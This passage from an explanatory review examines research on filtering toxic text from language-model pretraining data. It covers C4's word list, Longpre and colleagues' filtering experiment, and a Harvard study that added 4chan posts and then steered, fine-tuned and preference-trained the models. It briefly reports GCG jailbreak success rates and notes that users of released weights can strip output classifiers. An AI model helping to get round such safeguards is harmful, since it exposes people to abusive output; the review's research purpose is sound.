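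The second version makes this good evidence for removal, because it shows that losing text alone doesn't reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences themselves were contributing to it. However, Trhlik and colleagues plot the changes in bias without giving the figures. They repeated a different experiment with several random starting points and got similar results each time, but they don't report repeating this one. Their models are also very small and learn by filling in missing words, so they recommend checking promising results on larger models.

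Trhlik and colleagues suggest that rewriting worked poorly because Llama added its own style and biases to the corpus. Another possible explanation is that they told Llama to make each sentence harmless "without changing its meaning", and the meaning of a hateful sentence is often the problem. If someone writes that islanders are filthy thieves, a polite and faithful version might say that islanders have poor hygiene and little respect for property. A model could learn the same stereotype from either sentence.

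Rewriting can still make a model's output less toxic. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite a collection of hate speech and then trained existing models further on the result. For GPT2-XL, one of these models, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.42 to 0.18. The study trained models that were already pretrained and measured toxic generation rather than stereotypes, so it doesn't contradict the BabyLM result. Training on rewritten text may reduce toxic output without removing the stereotypes a model has learned. Alan Gribben's edition of *Huckleberry Finn* similarly replaced the slur but left the characters' contempt in place.

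Trhlik and colleagues' success with dropping toxic sentences doesn't justify the C4 word list. They used classifiers to find those sentences and removed only them, about one in thirty, whereas the C4 list removed whole pages containing a fifth of the text.

### Abuse and talk about abuse

The word list removed abuse, reports of abuse and ordinary writing about the people who suffer it. A model trained on the remaining text has fewer examples of abuse to imitate, but also fewer examples of people recognising it. The model also has less to learn from about gay people's lives, because the list removed pages such as advice for gay teenagers, which may contain no abuse.

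*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of sentences that a word list can't tell apart, because they all contain words that often appear on blocklists. In one, the writer tells gay people to keep their "disgusting perversion" in the closet. In another, a reporter quotes a radio host who told a man to get AIDS and die. The host's words are crueller, but the reporter puts them in quotation marks and calls the host a "shock jock". In a third, the writer confesses to an urge to swear after two weeks with the in-laws.

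Filtering could remove a lot of pages that discuss harmful subjects without promoting them. Mendu and colleagues estimate that such pages make up 3.4% to 10.6% of web corpora, while toxic pages make up 2.1% to 4.1%. Their classifier often confused the two. When it labelled a page as promoting hate or violence, it was right 59% of the time, and it found only 44% of the pages that actually did so.

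Prejudiced text can get past the word list if it contains none of the listed words. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5, with questions such as which of two women was a bad driver, when nothing in the text gave the answer. The model's choices favoured Jewish people 67% of the time and Arabs 37% of the time. In C4, words near "Jewish" were more often positive than words near "Arab". The researchers did not show that this difference caused the bias in the model's answers, which the word list had not prevented.

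One alternative is to hide the offensive word and keep the text around it. *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling* (2019) replaced discriminatory words in its corpus of old books with placeholders. A model trained on these books can't learn to write the slur, but it can learn what sort of person uses one and how others respond. It would still have to learn which words the placeholders stand for before it could recognise those words in a real message.

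Dodge and colleagues recommend against word lists altogether. They expect models trained on C4 to do badly with text by and about minorities, which is plausible, but they didn't test this by training a model without the list. In the BabyLM experiment, Trhlik and colleagues found a benefit from removing toxic sentences, but they didn't separate abuse from quotations of it, so nobody knows whether keeping the quotations would have reduced that benefit.

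## Models trained at rising levels of toxicity filtering

Longpre and colleagues ran the kind of test that Dodge and colleagues had not run. Their 2023 experiment is the main source for the claim that filtering toxic text makes a model worse at recognising it. They pretrained some models on a whole corpus and others on increasingly filtered versions, then compared how much abuse each model wrote and how well it spotted abuse. If sheltering makes a learner naive, models trained on more strictly filtered text should be worse at recognising abuse.

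### How the experiment worked

Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even in 2023. The researchers used two corpora: C4 without its word-list filter, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including web pages, books, medical papers, court filings and computer code.

For each corpus, they trained one model on all the text and one on the text left after filtering with Shutterstock's word list. They trained five more on text without the documents that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold, using a different threshold for each model (0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3). For C4, they also tried an inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06) and keeps the rest.

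To measure toxic generation, the researchers ran the RealToxicityPrompts test right after pretraining and counted how many toxic prompts and how many harmless prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. They also had the models continue sentences about people of different genders, races and religions.

After fine-tuning, the models were tested on recognising toxic text, using three collections of labelled examples. Social Bias Frames covers offensive posts and the stereotypes they imply. ToxiGen contains subtle prejudice about minority groups. DynaHate contains examples that people wrote over several rounds to fool a classifier. The recognition score is the percentage chance that a model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one, so 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing.

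The table gives the results for C4. The last three columns show average percentage changes from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Text kept | ToxiGen | DynaHate, round 4 | Recognition, all tests | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes below 0.06) | 92.2% | 91.4 | 85.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| None | 100% | 91.1 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 91.3 | 83.4 | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
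| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.6 | 83.9 | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 82.8 | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 90.5 | 81.9 | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 90.2 | 75.6 | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Word list | 78.6% | 90.7 | 81.8 | −1.8 | −25.6 | – |

The strictest filter cut the share of harmless openings that led to toxic text at least once in 25 tries by about half, from 41.8% to 19.8%. For toxic openings, the share fell from 84.6% to 55.0%, so even this model produced abuse from more than half of them. Perspective API both chose the text to delete and graded the results, which may make the filter look more effective than it was, as Hartmann and colleagues warned. The recognition scores don't have this problem because they come from separately labelled collections.

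The word list removed more text than the classifier for about the same reduction in toxic generation. On C4, the list removed 21% of the text and cut toxic generation by 25.6%, while the classifier's 0.7 threshold achieved nearly the same reduction by removing 14%. On the Pile, the list removed 29% of the text and did about as well as a classifier threshold that removed 19%.

### Where recognition fell

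The strictest filter lowered the ToxiGen score only slightly, from 91.1 to 90.2, but lowered the score on the fourth round of DynaHate from 84.2 to 75.6. Given one hateful and one harmless example from that round, the unfiltered model would rank them wrongly about 16 times in 100, and the filtered model about 24 times.

Longpre and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that even a strictly filtered model has trained on text like ToxiGen's, because ToxiGen's prejudice is mostly polite on the surface and a toxicity classifier leaves a lot of polite prejudice in the corpus. DynaHate's writers were trying to disguise hatred from a machine, and deliberate disguise was also the main problem for Plato's account of how good people recognise vice.

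The average loss of 5.2% also understates the effect of filtering, because random guessing scores 50. Counting only points above 50, the filtered model's score fell by about a quarter on DynaHate's fourth round and by about 12% on average over the four tests.

The 5.2% drop in recognition is the worst result in the experiment. Most of that drop appeared between the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, and only on C4. The strictest filter on the Pile removed as much text, but recognition fell by only 2.7%, and the score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.1 to 81.3. Toxic generation also fell less on the Pile, by 31.1%.

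### One training run for each filter

Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers trained only one model for each filter, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with larger models. Two models trained in the same way can get different scores by chance. The paper gives some idea of how different, because it reports two sets of results for unfiltered C4. Their scores on Social Bias Frames are 91.2 and 93.1, so a difference of a point or two on a single test means little.

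On C4, the average recognition score fell at every step from no filter to the strictest threshold, and it did so again on the Pile (−0.5, −0.9, −1.0, −1.6 and −2.7). If filtering made no difference, the six models trained on each corpus would fall in this order by chance once in 720 tries (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and both sets would do so about once in half a million. So recognition almost certainly gets worse as the filter gets stricter, though the size of the loss is uncertain.

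### Whether less text explains the loss

A stricter filter also leaves less text to train on, which might make the model worse at everything. The strictest filter removed 39% of C4.

Filtering shrank the corpus but didn't shorten the training. According to the published settings, every model trained on about 185 billion tokens. The strictest filter left roughly 120 billion tokens, based on Dodge and colleagues' count of the corpus, so the model trained on that text went through it about one and a half times. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cite earlier research in which repeated text began to lose its value only after about four passes.

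Longpre and colleagues also tested quality filters, and those results answer the objection better. They used a classifier from Google's PaLM model that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books. Its strictest setting kept only 45.6% of C4, less than any of the toxicity filters, yet recognition rose by 1.8%. (A caption in the paper describes a drop, but the numbers under it show a gain.) Losing text therefore can't be the whole explanation.

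This doesn't show that losing text is harmless. A quality filter removes a lot of spam, and the benefit of that could outweigh the cost of having less to learn from. Removing one source at a time from the Pile gives another comparison:

| What the researchers removed from the Pile | Share of text | Recognition | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Documents scoring above 0.5 | 19.3% | −1.6 | −26.7 |
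| Books | 6.9% | −1.3 | −6.2 |
| Common Crawl web pages | 26.9% | −1.9 | −2.1 |

Removing code that made up a fifth of the Pile did not reduce models' ability to recognize toxic text, while removing the same share of toxic documents did. This is a weak test, because code contains few insults. Books were the most toxic source in the Pile according to Perspective API and also among the best written, and removing them reduced recognition nearly as much as removing three times as much toxic text. In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores were longer and of higher measured quality than those with low scores. A strict toxicity filter therefore removes a good deal of careful prose along with the abuse, and losing that prose may explain some of the drop in recognition.

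Settling the question would require deleting the same amount of text at random and comparing the results. Trhlik and colleagues came close by dropping an equal number of harmless sentences, but they measured stereotypes rather than recognition of toxic text.

The inverse filter's results fit the idea that toxic text itself helps models recognize toxicity. It produced the highest score of any toxicity filter on all four tests, and researchers who later added posts from the forum 4chan to a corpus also found better recognition. But the inverse filter only raised the share of C4's text in documents scoring above 0.5 from 24.2% to about 26.2%. Question answering improved as well, which suggests that the documents it removed were poor training material in general. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters to anyone who mainly wants recognition, but in their results the strictest quality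 filter improved recognition slightly more and raised toxic generation by 9.6%, less than the inverse filter did.

The strictest toxicity filter lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average, which the paper says may be due to the smaller amount of text. The loss was 4.4% on questions drawn from the web and 0.3% on academic ones. Here too, the kind of text seems to matter more than the amount. Removing the Pile's code lowered scores by 0.1%, while removing its Common Crawl pages lowered them by 4.8%, and C4's strictest quality filter raised them by 0.7%.

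### What the recognition tests can hide

The fine-tuning before each recognition test lasted 10,000 steps, with 128 labelled examples in each. That much training could fill many of the gaps left by filtering. If "drusk", the invented slur for islanders, appears in the labelled examples, a model that has never seen the word will learn it there, and may then do as well on the test as a model that saw it in pretraining. If the word appears only in the test, fine-tuning will not have taught it to the filtered model.

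The scores therefore probably understate how naive the filtered models were before fine-tuning. A gap in a model's knowledge could matter more when people moderate text by giving the model written instructions without labelled examples, as many now do. Longpre and colleagues suspect that results with prompting would follow theirs closely, but they didn't test it.

More recent models show how much later training can improve the detection of harmful text, but not how much filtering weakened it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the model card for two models that the company released in 2025, says that OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* tests these models on two collections of harmful messages using F1, a score that combines the share of harmful messages a model catches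 with the share of its flags that are correct. The larger model scored 80.4% and 76.7%, and a version with further training for moderation scored 82.9% and 79.3%.

A model can recognise harmful text fairly well after some filtering and a lot of post-training. OpenAI didn't report results for the same model trained without the filter, and that model might have scored 77% or 90%. The filter may also have left most ordinary abuse in place, because it mainly targeted text about weapons.

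Anyone who repeats the experiment on a newer corpus will also have to check whether it contains the test examples. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) found 34% to 60% of the texts from three well-known hate-speech tests, in whole or in part, in Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. An unfiltered model might do well on such a test because it saw the posts in training, many of which the filter would have deleted. This overlap can't explain the large loss on DynaHate in Longpre and colleagues' experiment, because their copy of C4 dates from 2019 and DynaHate came out in 2021.

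### Choosing between less abuse and better recognition

Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining and deal with toxic generation afterwards. Post-training can make a model less abusive, but fine-tuning didn't fully restore the recognition lost to filtering.

However, their experiment measured toxic generation before any post-training and recognition after a good deal of it, so the two results aren't directly comparable. A developer who plans to post-train a chatbot needs to know how abusive the filtered and unfiltered models would be afterwards. Post-training might shrink the 52% gap to almost nothing, in which case the filter would have achieved little. The gap might also reappear whenever a user found a way round the post-training, as would follow from Rathi and Radford's argument that abilities are hard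 to remove.

Whether filtering is worthwhile probably depends on who will control the finished model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can check the output with a separate classifier. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't rely on that check, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the classifier and train the model further. Filtering is more attractive in that case, even if it makes the model somewhat worse at recognizing toxic text.

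A company could also avoid much of the conflict by using one model pretrained on filtered text for writing and another pretrained on unfiltered text for moderation. This would be expensive, and the writing model would still need to recognise a hateful request in order to decline it sensibly.

### What developers say they filter

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta left some sites that held a lot of personal information out of the training data but did no further filtering. It wanted people to be able to use the model for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and it wanted to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. Citing earlier research, it also said that the model would need fewer examples during safety training. But it warned developers to use the model only after "significant safety tuning".

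Meta estimated that 0.2% of its documents were toxic, whereas 24% of C4's text scored above 0.5 in Longpre and colleagues' experiment. Much of the gap may come from Meta's method, which used a different classifier and averaged the scores of each document's lines. A document with one toxic line scoring 1 and nineteen harmless lines scoring 0 would get 0.05 and count as clean. The 0.2% figure could therefore greatly understate the amount of abuse in an unfiltered corpus.

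The company didn't keep to this policy. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) reports that Meta blocked websites and particular words for Llama 3, its next main model. The survey covers 17 models and corpora. Some kind of safety filter was mentioned for all of them, but most of the reports on them didn't disclose the filtering rules.

Open projects have since described their filters in more detail, and the filters vary widely. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. Its developers removed the most toxic 5% of web documents in each language but exempted code, mathematics and educational pages, which they considered already filtered. When Longpre and colleagues removed about 5% of C4's text, recognition of toxic text fell by 0.9% and toxic generation by 9.0%, so a filter of this strength probably reduces both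 modestly. Removing the same share from every language also doesn't account for differences in how toxic their web pages are. If 2% of documents are abusive in one language and 10% in another, the rule deletes harmless pages in the first and leaves half the abuse in the second.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an American open model, describes starting with 252.6 billion documents and removing the pages with banned words in their web addresses, about 1% of the total. Rules for length, repetition and similar faults removed most of the rest, leaving 15% of the original documents. Developers also still use word lists. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German model for mobile phones, describes removing profane text with lists of terms and blocking whole categories of websites.

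Two projects for other languages kept the toxic documents they filtered out. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese project that put 2.9 million of them into a separate collection for research on detecting toxicity. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports the same practice for Hindi, with 498,892 documents. Other researchers could train one model with such a collection and one without it to repeat part of Longpre and colleagues' experiment. William Alexander's "Private Perusal Series" similarly kept passages of the Bible but set them apart, though his concern was readers' embarrassment.

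The largest companies disclose much less about their filtering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the model's training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic's June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* model card mentions filtering methods "including deduplication and classification". Either phrase could describe a filter that removed 1% of toxic text or nearly all of it.

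OpenAI's emphasis on biosecurity may reflect a difference between knowledge and behaviour. EleutherAI found that filtering could keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model even when someone later tried to train it back in, and asked why filtering doesn't seem to give the same lasting protection against toxicity. A model needs many facts to help make a pathogen but very few to be rude, and a user can supply most of those few in the prompt.

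### Unfiltered text and larger models

Developers also filter because they expect bad text to make a model worse in general. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto of Stanford tested this in May 2026 with five common filters for quality and language. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of random Common Crawl samples, often going through the same text many times. They measured how well each model predicted ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic texts.

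Small models and models trained only briefly did better with filtered text. On the smallest sample, however, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text rather than on any of the five filtered versions, one of which kept only 2% of the sample. A model with 330 million parameters even ended up predicting normal text better when researchers added documents with the words in random order to its training data. Perhaps it still learned from them which words tend to occur together.

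With larger samples, models needed much more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with 1 billion parameters had to go through a sample of 670 million tokens about once, but a sample of 10 billion about ten times. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl, filtering would stop helping at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training runs they know of. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest sample was 1/24,000 of the whole. For now, the result is compatible with Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality filters help.

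The study is weak evidence about toxicity filters, because the researchers measured neither toxic generation nor recognition of toxicity. They mainly measured how well the model predicted the next token, and a model can get better at predicting an encyclopedia while also getting better at continuing an abusive thread. They suggest that a large enough model can process bad text separately, so that it doesn't interfere with what the model learns from good text. If abuse works the same way, a large model could learn from it without becoming worse at anything else. But it would still have learned to write abuse, which users are far more likely to request than shuffled words.

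## Models trained with added 4chan posts

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University, tested how abusive models were after post-training, which Longpre and colleagues had not done. The researchers added posts from the forum 4chan to a fairly clean corpus. The resulting models wrote more abuse than a model trained on the clean corpus alone, but in most tests they wrote less once the researchers had prompted, steered or post-trained them.

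The idea of adding 4chan posts came from a weakness of post-training. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes earlier research in which preference training made a model less toxic without erasing the parts of it that promote toxic text. The model's activity bypassed those parts instead. The Harvard team reasoned that if post-training can't erase what a model has learned about toxicity, developers might do better to strengthen that knowledge, so that they can find the concept inside the model and suppress it without disturbing much else.

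### Why concepts overlap

At each token, a language model's internal activity is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point along a toxicity direction makes the model's text more toxic, and moving it the opposite way makes the text less toxic. If two directions are at right angles, a developer can move the point along one without moving it along the other.

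A space with M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to one another, but models seem to represent many more concepts than that. They do this by letting directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it with a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features appeared often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, spaced evenly around a circle. Overlapping features interfere with each other, but this does little harm if they seldom appear together.

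The Harvard team define a concept's entanglement as the largest overlap between its direction and any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1, so that vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 for a direction at right angles to all the others and 1 for a direction that lies along the same line as another. In the five-spoked wheel, neighbouring spokes have a cosine of 0.31 and spokes two apart have a cosine of −0.81, so each feature has an entanglement of 0.81. The sign doesn't matter, because moving the activity along one of those spokes changes the other feature either way.

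The more directions a model fits into a space, the more they must overlap. Suppose it has N = 12 concepts and M = 4 dimensions. Squaring the cosine of every direction with every direction, itself included, gives 144 numbers. Their sum is smallest when the directions spread evenly over the four dimensions, and it is then N²/M, or 36. Twelve of the numbers are 1, since each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself. The other 132 must add up to at least 24, so their average is at least 24/132, or 0.18. At least one cosine must therefore be as large as the square root of 0.18, which is 0.43. In general,

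largest entanglement ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1)M)].

Twelve directions can't quite reach this minimum. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that a perfectly even arrangement in M dimensions can have at most M(M + 1)/2 directions, which is ten in four dimensions. The best arrangement of twelve has a largest cosine of 0.5.

The bound doesn't determine which concepts overlap most. A model could keep one concept's direction nearly free of overlap by making the other directions overlap more with each other. The Harvard team expected rare concepts to overlap most, and tested this in a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

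### Rare sequences in a toy model

The training data came from three chains that cycled through the same four symbols in different orders. One chain might run A, B, C, D and back to A, while another runs A, C, B, D. The model can't predict from A alone whether B or C comes next, so it has to track which chain it is reading. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, so the model had 12 features to represent in four dimensions.

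The researchers made one chain rarer than the other two and trained the model ten times on each mixture. When the chain was very rare, its features were much more entangled than the rest. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8. That average is well above 0.5, so the model was not packing its features efficiently, and lack of space can't be the only reason they overlapped.

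Real models have far more dimensions. The researchers report 1,024 for their main model, which keeps the bound at or below about 0.03 however many concepts the model represents. A rare concept in such a model may still overlap heavily with others, but only because of training. Liu and colleagues found some support for this in larger toy models with up to 10,240 features, where frequent features were nearly at right angles to one another and rare ones overlapped more.

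### Frequency in real pretraining data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of frequency in full-sized models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. For 24 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, they counted how often the two halves of each fact ("Miles Davis" and "trumpet", for example) appeared together in the training data. They then tested whether a simple linear formula could approximate how the model gets from musician to instrument. When it could, they were able to edit the model's activity for Miles Davis so that the model named the guitar instead.

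The more often the pairs appeared together, the more often the edit worked (a correlation of 0.82). In a model with 7 billion parameters, it worked more than 90% of the time once the pairs for a kind of fact had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000 times. These thresholds were the same early and late in training.

A model can also give a fact correctly without representing it in this form. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger model still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edit worked only 44% of the time. Similarly, a model trained on little abusive text might recognise abuse reasonably well, and so not be naive, but still be hard to steer away from it.

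Merullo and colleagues observed a correlation rather than changing the data, and they studied only facts. Toxicity is a much vaguer concept and takes many forms, so nobody can count its occurrences the same way.

### Adding 4chan posts to C4

The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The Harvard team pretrained versions of it on C4 alone and on C4 plus enough 4chan posts to make up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the corpus. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so the total rose from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. They trained two models on each mixture, from different random starting points.

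*Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes the archive that the posts came from. The archive contains 134.5 million posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board between 2016 and 2019. People post there anonymously with very little moderation, and 4chan uses the board to contain material that is distasteful even by the site's standards. "Nazi" was the most popular of the flags that users can choose to display instead of their country's.

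C4 is much less toxic than 4chan, but the Harvard team slightly overstated the contrast by treating C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic. The word list used to filter C4 left a good deal of prejudice in the corpus, and many people on the 4chan board were discussing the news, with posts peaking at 390,000 on the day of the 2016 American election.

The models became steadily more accurate at recognising toxicity as the share of 4chan text in their training data increased. The researchers tested this by showing each model four examples and then asking it whether statements from ToxiGen, a collection of subtle prejudice about minority groups, were toxic. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar relation after fine-tuning, but had only suspected that it would hold for prompting.

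Adding 4chan posts hardly changed the models' general ability. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan posts, 32.8% when the posts made up 20% of the training data, and 31.4% when they made up 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so these models were too weak to show whether toxic text would harm a more capable model.

### What the probes found

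To look for the concept of toxicity inside the models, the researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head to predict from that head's activity whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Olmo-1B has 384 of them, 16 in each of its 24 layers.

Probes on a model trained with 25% 4chan posts were only about 0.9 percentage points more accurate on average than probes on a model trained without them. The model with 4chan posts also had more heads on which probes were highly accurate. This second difference matters more because steering alters only the best heads.

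The researchers conclude that the toy result carries over to the larger model, but they didn't measure entanglement in that model. A probe can be accurate even if the direction it finds overlaps with other concepts. For example, if toxic statements in the test often mention religion, a direction that partly represents religion would make the probe more accurate but also make steering more damaging.

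Probes also can't show that a model uses what they detect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the kinds of evidence about a model's concepts and puts a successful probe near the bottom for this reason. A stronger claim requires changing the activity and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour, as steering does.

### How steering works

The team used a method that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg had developed earlier with two other colleagues. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used it to make models more truthful, and raised one model's score for truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method has four steps:

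1. Train a probe on every attention head and rank the heads by accuracy.
2. Choose the best heads (30 in the 4chan experiment) and find a direction for each one that separates the two kinds of text.
3. Measure σ, how much each head's activity normally varies along its direction.
4. While the model writes, shift the activity of the chosen heads at every token.

The shift can be written as

new activity = old activity + α × σ × θ,

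where θ is a direction of length 1 pointing away from toxicity and α is the strength that the developer chooses. The Harvard team used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

If σ is 0.5 for a head, weak steering moves its activity 2 units away from toxicity. If the direction for medical advice has a cosine of 0.8 with the toxicity direction, the same shift also moves the activity 1.6 units along the medical direction, which may garble the model's medical answers. With a cosine of 0.1, the unwanted movement is only 0.2 units. The researchers wanted toxicity to be less entangled for this reason.

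The measure of damage is the model's loss on ordinary web text, which is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. A rise of 0.05 means the model typically gives that token about 5% less probability, and a rise of 0.6 means about 45% less.

### Steering at equal cost

The researchers had each model continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective API then scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan posts.

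| 4chan posts | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| None | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
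| 10% | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 on ToxiGen compared with 41.4. Weak steering lowered its score to 16.3 but lowered the clean model's only to 36.3.

Comparing the models at the same steering strength is a little misleading, because strong steering raised loss by 0.28 in the clean model and by 0.61 in the model trained on 4chan posts. If toxicity was less entangled in the second model, steering ought to have damaged it less. One possible explanation is that α multiplies σ, and a model trained on a lot of abuse probably varies more along the toxicity direction, so the same α would push it further.

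Comparing results with a similar loss is fairer. The model with 4chan posts had a loss of 2.65 with weak steering, and the clean model had a loss of 2.72 with medium steering. The model with 4chan posts scored clearly better on ToxiGen (16.3 versus 28.3), but the two models scored almost the same on RealToxicityPrompts (20.1 versus 20.4).

That comparison is slightly unfair to the model with 4chan posts, because its loss was lower. A straight line between the clean model's results under weak and medium steering suggests that at a loss of 2.65 it would score about 34.5 on ToxiGen and 23.8 on RealToxicityPrompts. At that loss, the model with 4chan posts has an advantage of 18 points on ToxiGen and about 4 on RealToxicityPrompts. The same calculation at a loss of 2.85 gives the clean model about 21.4 and 14.7, compared with 8.2 and 14.3 for the model with 4chan posts. With heavier steering,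 then, the 4chan posts still helped a lot on ToxiGen but made almost no difference on RealToxicityPrompts.

The difference between the tests may come from how the researchers looked for toxicity. They trained their probes on ToxiGen, so the directions they found should work best on similar text. ToxiGen's toxic prompts also target ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people, and posts on the 4chan board attack many of the same groups. RealToxicityPrompts contains openings that models tend to continue with toxic text of all kinds, including plain swearing.

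The prompting results are easier to interpret, because both models had the same loss. The researchers put a short instruction before each text, beginning "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction lowered the score of the model with 4chan posts from 46.1 to 24.8 but left the clean model's almost unchanged, at 31.0. This looks like naivety, as if the clean model had learned too little about toxic content to avoid it when told to. But the same instruction lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score by 9 points, so that model had learned enough to respond to it in some settings.

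### Fine-tuning and preference training

The researchers also tried two common post-training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The datasets were general ones meant to produce a helpful assistant and were not designed to teach about toxicity.

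| 4chan posts | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the model with 10% 4chan posts scored 15 points higher than the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts. Fine-tuning removed that entire gap, leaving the models with 4chan posts only about 1 to 2 points less toxic than the clean model. This partly answers a question Longpre and colleagues left open, because it shows that a large difference in toxicity between base models can disappear after ordinary post-training.

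The benefit was much larger with DPO. The model trained with 10% 4chan posts scored less than half as high as the clean model on RealToxicityPrompts, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. This is better evidence for including toxic data than the steering results on the same test, and more relevant to developers, who use preference training far more widely than steering. Perhaps DPO works best when a model already represents the difference between the two answers in a pair, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

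The team also attacked the models with GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of 200 requests to the clean model and 82% of those to the model with 10% 4chan posts. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. A gap this large between the steered models would arise by chance about one time in eight. Strong steering also made the model with 4chan posts much worse at predicting text in general, so it may have failed to give usable harmful answers simply because it wrote badly.

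### Why 10% worked best

Toxicity after steering fell as the researchers added 4chan posts up to 10% of the corpus, then rose again, but stayed below the clean model's level. DPO worked best with 10% 4chan posts on one test and 15% on the other, but with two training runs for each mixture, that difference is too small to mean much. Seery and colleagues reported a curve of the same shape for human adversity, with the best results at a moderate dose, but nothing suggests that the causes are related.

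Entanglement does not easily explain the rise beyond 10%, because adding more data kept reducing entanglement in the toy model. A likelier explanation is that extra toxic text has two competing effects. It makes the model easier to correct, but it also makes the uncorrected model more toxic, so there is more toxicity to remove. If the first effect levels off while the second continues, toxicity after correction is lowest at an intermediate amount of toxic text.

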